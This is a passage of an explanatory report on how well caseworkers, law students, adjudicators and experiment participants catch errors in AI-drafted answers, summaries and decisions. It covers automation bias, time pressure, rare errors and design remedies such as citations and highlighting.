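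If so, "plateau" may be slightly misleading. People who accept suggestions at a fixed rate will fall further behind the chatbot as its accuracy rises, without any change in their behaviour at 90%. A straight line, on which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.57 points to the caseworker's score, fits the results slightly better than dividing the chatbots into low, medium and high quality. But only five to eight people saw each chatbot with accuracy below 96%, too few to settle the shape of the curve.

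Carelessness does not explain the gap. More than a third of participants failed the attention check, but those who passed scored 76.6% with the best chatbots, almost exactly the same as the whole group.

Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, people ignoring good advice will become a much bigger problem than people following bad advice. This is probably right in terms of total errors, but a client may see it differently. When a caseworker ignores a correct suggestion, the client gets the same wrong answer they would have gotten without the chatbot, whereas following a wrong suggestion can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

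In real offices, underreliance can simply mean not opening the tool. Chen and colleagues also describe a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week, and use declined over time.

### How well a court checks debt claims without AI

The control group's 49% shows that unaided people also make many errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in a real public body before testing an AI tool for it.

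A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. Many of the plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. California law lists what a debt buyer must prove, such as the date of the last payment and the chain of companies that have owned the debt. Since the defendant usually isn't there to point out a flaw, the check by court staff is often the only one.

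The court sends staff as many as 30,000 debt requests a year for this check. Worledge and colleagues estimate from the number of requests and the attorneys' available hours that an attorney spends an average of four minutes on each case and must verify over a dozen requirements in that time. A case file is about 55 pages long.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a debt buyer's request. Three trained law students judged each case separately, at an average of 14 minutes, and the majority view counted. They found that:

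- 4% had a major defect, such as an expired time limit, that should have prevented any judgment
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount
- 32% had errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct first.

Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court may issue over a thousand wrong debt judgments a year.

One part of the sample was drawn from requests regardless of their outcome. Six of these 92 requests had major defects, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds that the audit covered. Six cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since a court that caught a third of such defects would still miss six in a row about 9% of the time. The audit's labels are also imperfect, since the students agreed less often on some requirements than on others. Even so, staff with legal training, the complete file and the authority to refuse let defective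 claims through with no machine involved. A fair test of an AI tool has to compare it with this kind of review rather than with a perfect reviewer.

### Law students with a cited assistant

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant for the job. For each legal requirement, a language model picks out quotations and tables from the filings, software confirms that they appear there, and the model marks the requirement as satisfied or not satisfied, with a short explanation. The reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage in the original filing.

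The researchers tested it on 66 law students, whom they trained for 80 minutes alongside a court attorney and gave printed reference material. They then randomly assigned the students to two rooms, only one of which had the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases against a checklist of seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied.

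Students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement with the assistant (about 94% compared with 88%). Review took about 13 seconds (26%) less per requirement. The biggest gains came where students had to search many pages for one fact. Accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of last payment, for example, and from 86% to 95% on the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt.

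The accuracy figures combine two things that matter differently to a court, catching defective claims and letting sound ones through:

| Type of defect | Defects caught without assistant | Defects caught with assistant | Sound claims wrongly rejected without assistant | Sound claims wrongly rejected with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 7% | 9% |
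| Needs correction first | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 31% | 18% |

The assistant clearly helped students find inflated amounts. For the most serious defects, though, the difference was a single case, and much of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms. Unaided students rejected claims too readily, while the court rejects almost none. Worledge and colleagues think the students' strictness may have hidden a larger benefit, since an assistant could prompt a lenient court to refuse more bad claims. But an attorney who rarely refuses a claim might instead accept a finding of "satisfied" without checking it and dispute one of "not satisfied". The trial cannot show which would happen.

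The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. To measure over-reliance, the researchers compared students who had seen a wrong recommendation with students who had judged the same requirement unaided. The unaided students generally did slightly better, so the wrong recommendations misled some students. Overall accuracy still rose because good recommendations corrected more errors than wrong ones caused.

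The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements. Students who used it did about one percentage point better, a difference that Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. On one requirement, whether the debt buyer was asking for more than it had originally claimed, students with the assistant scored 91% and the assistant alone 93%. Still, the students did roughly as well as a good tool and often better, whereas caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot scored more than 20 points below it.

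### Drafted questions for unemployment claims

Both experiments gave reviewers a short answer to judge. Officials who check a letter or a report have to judge a whole text, and researchers then have to rely on expert opinion instead of an answer key. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind at the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment.

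The department's adjudicators decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, the adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on past claims, one to suggest topics to ask about and the other to draft questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

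Eight adjudicators worked through old claims in which the worker had quit, using the tool in some weeks but not in others. Six of the department's quality and management staff then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

Magesh and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between questionnaires written with and without the tool. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which could easily be due to chance. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and all said it was important to edit its drafts. On complicated claims, the time they spent editing cancelled out the time the draft saved.

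The adjudicators' unaided work during the trial was also better than the department's ordinary work. In 56% of comparisons, reviewers preferred it to the questionnaire the department had sent, and in 26% they preferred the department's version. Magesh and colleagues suggest possible reasons: the volunteers may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog, or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. Any of these would also make people better at catching errors in a trial than at work, and the same caution applies to the law students and the caseworkers.

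The drafts in the Colorado trial contained no planted mistakes, so the trial does not give the rate at which reviewers caught mistakes. Usage records cannot provide that rate either. Outside government, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. That is an override rate of about 80%, but it does not show whether the rejected drafts were the bad ones.

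### Why the law students did better than the caseworkers

| | Food stamps | Debt judgments | Unemployment claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 125 nonprofit caseworkers | 66 law students | 8 government adjudicators |
| What the tool produced | An answer to a question | A finding on each requirement | Draft questions |
| Time | About 37 seconds per question | Up to 10 minutes per case | No pressure from a backlog |
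| Material to check against | Client card only | Full filings, with cited passages | Worker's and employer's accounts |
| Standard of correctness | Auditors' answers | Majority of three annotators | Blind preference of quality staff |

Time does not explain the difference between the caseworkers and the law students. Caseworkers with a chatbot spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, and law students with the assistant averaged about the same on each requirement. The students got more out of that time because they could look at the evidence. A caseworker who doubted a suggestion could check it only against memory, since the suggestions carried no citations and the rules of the test prohibited looking anything up.

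The law students had also just trained for the exact task, and without help they were right 88% of the time, compared with 49% for the caseworkers. Someone who knows the subject that well may catch errors whether or not the tool cites its sources. Neither experiment compared the same tool with and without citations, so how much the citations helped the students is unknown.

The food-stamp test also contained far more bad advice than most reviewers would see from a tool in actual use. Up to 47% of a caseworker's suggestions were wrong, compared with about 7% of the assistant's findings in the debt trial. The caseworkers' agreement rate hardly changed, although people might grow more alert when errors are common.

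In both experiments, each question or checklist line named the fact that mattered, so a law student whose assistant overlooked a problem with the payment date still had to give an answer about it. The students' success in correcting wrong findings is therefore weak evidence about omission errors.

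## Time pressure, caseload and rare errors

The law students in the debt trial had to answer every line of a checklist, so they could not skip the check. But an official with a queue of claims can sign a draft without opening the source record, and has to decide how much time to spend on each one. A simple model shows what that decision depends on.

### When checking pays for the official

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong, *q* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the cost to the official of a missed error and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worth the official's while when

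*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*, or *L* > *c* ÷ (*p* × *q*).

The check and *L* are both measured in minutes of the official's work. *L* can include a reprimand, the work of redoing a decision after an appeal, or a bad conscience. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors. The table gives the value that *L* must exceed for the two error rates reported for the Home Office's summaries and for two lower ones.

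| Share of drafts that are wrong | Checking pays if a missed error costs the official more than |
|---|---|
| 22% | 114 minutes |
| 9% | 278 minutes |
| 5% | 500 minutes |
| 1% | 2,500 minutes |

If 5% of drafts are wrong, checking each one saves the official time only if a missed error would take more than a full working day to deal with. If 1% are wrong, it would have to take more than a working week. Many errors are also never discovered, because an applicant may not know that a summary left something out. If only one error in five is discovered, each of those would have to take 2,500 minutes of the official's time, even when 5% of drafts are wrong.

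This calculation leaves out the claimant's loss. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong, and a missed error means an extra hour of work for the official and 60 hours of work on an appeal for the claimant. A check then saves the official about half a minute on average, so the official has no reason to spend 20 minutes on it. But the check should still be done, because it saves the official and claimant about 29 minutes combined.

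Better tools also give officials less reason to check. Suppose a missed error takes up 1,000 minutes of an official's time, and a check takes 20 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If the tool gets 5% of drafts wrong, a check saves 40 minutes on average, so the official checks all 1,000 drafts and misses 10 of the 50 errors. If the agency then buys a tool that gets only 2% wrong, a check saves only 16 minutes on average, so the official stops checking. This frees 333 hours, but all 20 errors now go through, twice as many as before.

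Real officials don't do this arithmetic, and they can skim a file instead of choosing between a full check and none. The model also assumes that they know how often the tool is wrong, which the caseworkers in the food-stamp experiment did not. The model is still useful for seeing which quantities matter.

### Lipsky on frontline officials

Checking a draft mainly takes time that the official could have spent on other work. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, gives the classic account of this pressure among teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. These workers have wide discretion and never enough time for everyone who needs them. Hiring more of them doesn't clear the queue for long, because more people seek a service when it becomes easier to get.

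Lipsky argued that frontline workers cope by rationing their attention. They sort people into standard types, rely on routines, make some people wait and focus on the cases where their effort seems most likely to succeed. Managers can usually count closed cases but can't easily see how well workers handled them, so the work shifts towards what managers count. In his view, these habits together make up the policy the public receives, whatever the written rules require.

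On this account, using a ready-made summary is another routine for getting through the queue, so an official who signs a plausible draft unread isn't necessarily lazy or in awe of the machine. The time a summary saves, such as the 23 minutes per transcript in the Home Office pilot, will tend to go into the next case instead of into checking.

Lipsky's account concerns public officials, but it long predates language models and gives no estimate of how much worse checking gets as caseloads grow. The Los Angeles attorneys' four-minute reviews and the Colorado adjudicators' better work without a backlog are consistent with it, but measuring the effect would require comparing the same officials under light and heavy caseloads, which neither study did.

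### How often a check finds the error

The 80% in the model was an assumption, and experiments with medical students suggest that it is generous. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. For some patients the system gave no alerts, for others it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine, and for the rest it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The students knew that alerts could be wrong and that they should follow the built-in drug reference if the two disagreed.

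| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The first row shows omission errors, and the second shows commission errors made when the alerts were wrong. Unaided students caught about half of the dangerous prescriptions, compared with 22% for students who received wrong alerts.

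*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a follow-up analysis of the system's logs, found that students who opened any references spent 34% of their task time reading them when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when they were correct. Students who never opened the page on the dangerous medicine made more omission errors. Of those who did open it, 35% still prescribed the medicine when there were no alerts and 46% did when the alerts were wrong, so students who opened the page avoided the error only 54% to 65% of the time. If checking catches only 54% of errors, the model's threshold for a tool with a 5% error rate rises from 500 minutes to about 740.

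Lyell and colleagues expected students to do worse on complicated cases. The simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of information, and the complicated ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 79% of simple cases and 75% of complicated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interrupting them with a dose calculation made no difference either.

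This looks like evidence against the idea that mental overload causes automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017) had supported that idea in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of 40 studies, six of them in health care. Many researchers had believed that the bias appears only when people do several tasks at once, but they found it in single tasks too, typically ones that involved a diagnosis and where the output was hard to verify. Both results could be right if even the simple prescribing cases were hard to verify, since each medicine had to be checked against the patient's conditions, test results and allergies.

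Another analysis of the same experiment found that students who made omission errors had experienced a lower mental load than those who avoided them. They seem to have missed the danger because they put in less effort, which an alert system makes easy to do. The logs are also some evidence that students may have had a fixed amount of effort to give. Students spent about 34% of their time reading references on simple cases and 20% on complicated ones. Given the median time for each kind of case, that is roughly a minute of reading whether the case had three medicines or eight. This is only an estimate, because the percentages leave out cases in which a student opened no reference.

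Reviewers also miss some types of error more often than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with 2,784 online workers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Participants checked emissions figures that, according to the screen, an AI had taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions at the bottom of the screen. A drafted decision that misapplies a rule is most like this last group, because the official has to understand the rule to see the mistake.

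Beck and colleagues also tested two factors in the model, effort and incentives for accuracy. Participants who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, so they were no less accurate overall (68%, against 66% for the others). Extra work seems to discourage people from making changes, whether or not they are needed. A bonus for accuracy had no clear effect, but it was only 75 pence for the top tenth of participants, an average of 7.5 pence across everyone, so this is a weak test of what a serious penalty would do.

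The time and effort needed for checking depend partly on what the reviewer has to look through. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who judged AI answers against a full document took longer and found it more work than people who had the relevant passages picked out for them.

### Deciding against the clock

Students in the prescribing experiment could choose to spend less time, but other experiments have set the time for participants. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 47 online workers predicted whether school students would pass or fail a course, using facts such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 examples, learned that the AI was 85% accurate and then made 36 predictions with its advice. In eight of the 36, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so a participant who had learned the task had good reason to disagree.

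Participants got 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per prediction, in randomly ordered blocks. They disagreed with the reversed, and therefore wrong, predictions 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. The trend is statistically significant but imprecise, as expected with only two reversed predictions per person at each time limit. The confidence interval for the gain over those 15 seconds runs from 1.5 to 27 percentage points. No group worked without advice, so some of the gain may come from people judging better when they have longer to think.

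Rastogi and colleagues concluded, as also follows from the model, that when time is short, reviewers should spend more of it where *p* is high, which means on cases where the AI reports low confidence. In a second experiment, this policy was no more accurate overall than giving every case the same time, although it did help people reject wrong predictions made with low confidence. It can't help with errors that the tool makes confidently.

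Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles in which participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the 316 online participants saw a clock that counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. Nothing happened when it ran out except that the numbers turned red. These are the results for people who saw the advice together with the puzzle, and for people who had no advice:

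| | No clock | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong or inferior advice | 41% | 59% |
| Score with advice | 77% | 74% |
| Score without advice | 66% | 51% |
| Time per puzzle with advice | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |

Time pressure made people much more likely to accept bad advice (p = 0.008), but their average score with advice barely changed, because most advice was good and following it was quick. An office that measured only speed and average quality would conclude that its staff were coping well. Advice also helped people most when they were under time pressure, which lowered their score without advice by 15 points.

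In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked with and without time pressure in turn, and they did not follow bad advice significantly more often under pressure. The likely reason is that people who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after it was removed. If officials do the same, habits formed during a backlog could persist after it clears.

Neither experiment used a language model. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested one in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, with a task closer to casework. They asked 393 online participants to act as city councillors and decide, in an essay, whether to accept a company's offer over water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot that had all the documents, either throughout or only in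 the first or last third of the time. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how far to trust them, and lost points for invented information and mistakes.

| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

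With 10 minutes, people who started with the chatbot wrote the best essays. With 30 minutes the order reversed, though the individual gaps between groups were not statistically significant. The results show more clearly that people who started with the chatbot gained little from the extra time. People without a chatbot found about two more arguments on average when they had 30 minutes. People who had the chatbot throughout found almost none beyond those it gave them, and they remembered less of the documents than people who worked alone.

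Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misstated a document, so their experiment measures how deeply people engaged with the record, not whether they caught mistakes. Still, it suggests that agencies may not fix poor checking by allowing more time, because an official who reads the summary first may not use the extra minutes to look for what is missing from it.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cautions that people who quickly accept a chatbot's answer under a 15-minute limit may be managing their time rather than misplacing their trust. The two can also occur together. A participant in *PaperTrail* (2026), a study of a tool for checking AI answers about research papers, said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". That can be a reasonable choice for a reviewer facing a deadline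 but a bad one for the claimant.

All these participants were online workers, students or research volunteers. The results support the claim that time limits make people check less, but the effect could be much larger or smaller among officials, who know their rules and answer for their decisions.

### Errors that hardly ever come up

In the model, a better tool lowers *p* but doesn't change *q*. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target in a picture, suggest that *q* falls too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the result that started this research, in which the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%.

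In 1,000 pictures at the higher rate, people miss 35 of 500 targets. At the lower rate, they miss three of 10. So rarity alone doesn't make a better tool worse, because there are fewer errors to miss. It does remove part of the benefit, since targets fell fifty-fold but misses only about twelve-fold. Errors multiply as the model predicted only if people stop looking.

This is also the only part of the evidence on rare errors that includes public employees. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and Transportation Security Administration officers, who screen passengers at US airports, miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although rarity may not be the only cause.

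Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the reason affects what an agency should do. If people put in less effort because a find is unlikely, as in the model, then raising the stakes should help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation reduces the problem, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports the same for reward. But in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. Someone whose mind has wandered isn't weighing effort against the stakes, so a threat of discipline may do little to bring their attention back.

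Remedies for missing rare targets have been disappointing so far. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known targets to breast screening was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

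The evidence is thinner for work with text. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review for clinicians, describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is usually reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. The food-stamp caseworkers did not agree with the chatbot significantly more often when it was nearly always right, but they had only 45 questions to get used to it.

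Baggage screening is easier in one respect, because the weapon is in the image being checked. An official reviewing a summary has to look in the transcript for an omitted fact, and has the least reason to do so when the summaries are usually good.

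## Experiments that change how the draft is shown and checked

Reviewers who have little time, or little reason to expect an error, may still check a draft if checking is quick or if something makes them stop and think first. Researchers have tried changing what reviewers see, when they see it and what they are held accountable for. Few of these experiments involved officials. Selten and colleagues tested explanations on Dutch police officers and found no significant effect on trust, and another team tested explanations on retired officers. Most other participants were students or online volunteers. An agency has to weigh each remedy against the time its tool saves. In the Home Office pilot, the tool saved 23 minutes per transcript review.

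### Highlighting the record

Software can highlight the important passages of a record instead of summarizing it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches with 206 students from nine US law schools. The students read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about the facts, the legal claims and the strength of each case. They had no time limit and could reread the complaint while answering. The researchers randomly gave them a one-sentence AI summary, highlighting on the words that most influenced that summary, both or neither.

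Students with highlighting alone took 941 seconds on average, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds of students without help. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both seemed slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for this is weaker. All four groups answered between 85% and 88% of the factual questions correctly.

In one case, the whole summary was that the defendant had employed the plaintiff on different terms because of his race. That is too little to answer a detailed question, so the result is weak evidence about the longer summaries that asylum officials use. An earlier test by Norkute and colleagues, described by Nielsen and colleagues, is closer to an official's task because two legally trained employees had to check AI summaries against complaints. The same shading cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint, but shading the words that appeared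 in both the summary and the complaint saved no time.

Highlighting should be less likely than a summary to leave reviewers unaware of a fact, because the whole record stays on the screen. Nielsen and colleagues found that students with highlighting divided their time between the parts of a complaint in the same proportions as students without it. But the researchers used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had judged fit to publish, 58 out of 100, so the experiment can't show what happens when the software shades the wrong passages. Students also spent only five to seven minutes on each complaint. An official hurrying through a 50-page transcript might skip the unshaded pages, even if one of them contains an important fact.

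### Explanations and citations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources on 308 US adults. Participants answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, after seeing an answer from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources.

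| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Even so, people with sources alone caught only 32% of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so people might catch a larger share of ordinary errors.

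A drafted decision contains its own reasoning, so the last row is the closest to a draft with citations. In that case, adding sources only brought agreement with wrong answers back down to about the level for an answer given without reasoning or sources.

The best design also depends on whether the agency cares more about average accuracy or about catching the tool's errors. If the tool is right 90% of the time, these figures imply that people would average about 74% accuracy with an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone give the highest average accuracy only if the tool is right less than about 57% of the time. But people with sources alone caught 32% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for people who also had an explanation.

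Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who open sources may be more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected answers because no sources came with them, a clue that would disappear in an office where every draft had citations.

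People spent about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). At that rate, checking 20 statements in a summary would take about 20 of the 23 minutes that the Home Office tool saves. But in the Los Angeles debt trial, law students whose tool gave citations worked faster than students without the tool, perhaps because each link opened the exact passage instead of a whole web page.

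Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people check the answer quickly. Finding a way through a maze takes a long time, for example, but anyone can check a path that the software has drawn. They sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In the five where it did, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did better, but they also did so when shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Two of those three come from Bansal and colleagues (2021), who tested explanations on logic problems and on judging the tone of a text.

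Five successes is a small number, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed a check. But their argument shows why explaining a fraud score helps so little, since a list of influential factors doesn't show whether this claimant committed fraud. They also point out that some answers are harder to check than others. For example, one wrong path doesn't prove that a maze has no exit. Similarly, an official can use a citation to confirm that the applicant mentioned a police visit, but no set of citations can confirm that the summary left out nothing important from the transcript.

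### Retired police officers and patrol sites

Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations on 12 police officers who had retired from the Dutch force within the previous five years. They chose retired officers partly because serving officers were hesitant to take part while the European Union's AI Act was under discussion.

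In each of eight rounds, an officer read investigation notes and chose a site to patrol. An AI assistant then recommended a site, and the officer made a final choice. The assistant was wrong in four rounds. Some officers saw only the recommendation, and others also saw an explanation in text, graphics or both.

Officers who saw both text and graphics reported more trust in the assistant, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others. None of the explanations made officers noticeably better at following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. With 12 officers in four groups, the study could have detected only a very large effect. But a second study with 180 members of the public also found no effect on well-placed trust, although participants rated explanations with graphics as more useful than no explanation.

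The researchers had decided in advance which site would count as correct, since nobody can know where a patrol would have done the most good. The results are therefore better evidence about how people respond to explanations than about policing. They suggest that an agency shouldn't keep an explanation feature just because staff say they like it.

### When a summary changes the tone

Checking statements one by one also fails to catch a summary in which every statement is true but the overall impression is wrong. Suppose the asylum applicant said that the police came "in spring, I think, I was already in hiding". The summary could state that she was unable to give a date, which is accurate but makes her sound evasive.

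Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that language models' summaries changed the tone of the original in 26% of cases, for example from neutral to negative. The researchers then asked 70 people to read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for review readers, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

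The researchers picked examples in which the tone changed most, such as from negative to positive, so the experiment measures the effect of a large change, not how often one happens. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reports on summaries of 1,000 reviews of electronic goods. Depending on the model, 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review positive. If 20 summaries in 1,000 did this and each raised the chance of a purchase by 32 percentage points, about six decisions would change. Smaller changes in tone were much more common, but nobody measured their effect on buyers.

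The same version covers news interviews, which resemble asylum transcripts more than product reviews do. The summaries changed the interviews' tone in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly from neutral to negative or the reverse. The models were small or old, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also tried 18 ways of fixing such problems, and none worked for every model and task. One method summarised the beginning, middle and end of a text separately. With one model, it made summaries of product reviews match the whole text better, but the share that leaned towards the opening rose from 7% to 15%.

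No one tested officials. They may know better than shoppers what to look for, but they would still have to read the record to notice that the tone had changed.

### Reading or deciding first

An official who reads the record before the summary forms a view that the summary hasn't shaped. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order matters in an experiment with 278 US adults. Participants read a description of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table or garbage bags and rated the product. They rated it again after seeing an AI summary or customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries so that some were positive and others negative.

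What people read first influenced their judgment most. Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, while summaries had more influence when they came first. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also said the reviews were more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. That underestimation is one more reason to be careful with the Home Office interviews in which no decision-maker felt influenced by a summary.

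Reading the source first is therefore a promising remedy, but a slow one. The reviews in the experiment were short, while an official who reads a 50-page transcript before opening the summary has already used the time the summary was meant to save. The summary could still help the official remember the transcript or find a passage in it.

A stronger measure is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Mehrotra and colleagues describe research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on this and other "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept advice. With these features, explanations helped people match their trust to the system's reliability. Everyone in Mehrotra and colleagues' own experiments chose a site before seeing the AI's choice, so the results can't show whether choosing first helped.

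People may also keep their first answer when the advice is better. The legal professionals studied by Kennedy and colleagues usually stayed closer to their own first estimate than to the advice, which helps when the advice is bad but hurts when it is good.

An official who decides before seeing the AI draft has to do the whole case without help. An agency could require this in one case out of five and keep about four fifths of the time the drafts save, but the other four cases would have no protection against automation bias.

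### Arguments for more than one answer

An easier way to make people think is to have the software present arguments for several answers instead of recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* with 450 people who were reporting illegal posts on a mock social media site. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had to pick the provision that each illegal post broke and give reasons. One group had no help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For the two groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

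When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion, and their mistakes were closer to the correct provision. The single suggestion made decisions faster when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons people wrote, and sometimes made them worse than those of people without AI help. This is worrying for drafted refusals because the applicant and the tribunal depend on the written reasons. The participants weren't officials, but matching facts to a legal category is an ordinary part of casework.

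*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a language model that was right about 75% of the time. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

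Remedies that make people more sceptical tend to improve their accuracy when the tool is wrong and reduce it when the tool is right. If a tool is right 75% of the time, a loss of accuracy on its right answers cancels out a gain three times as large on its wrong ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the loss cancels out a gain 19 times as large. An agency may still want the remedy if following a wrong draft does more harm than rejecting a right one, but average accuracy won't reflect this benefit.

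In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and researched them online. One group also got guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People who already have an answer in mind may search for support instead of testing it. Giving officials time to check a draft may therefore sometimes strengthen their belief in its mistakes.

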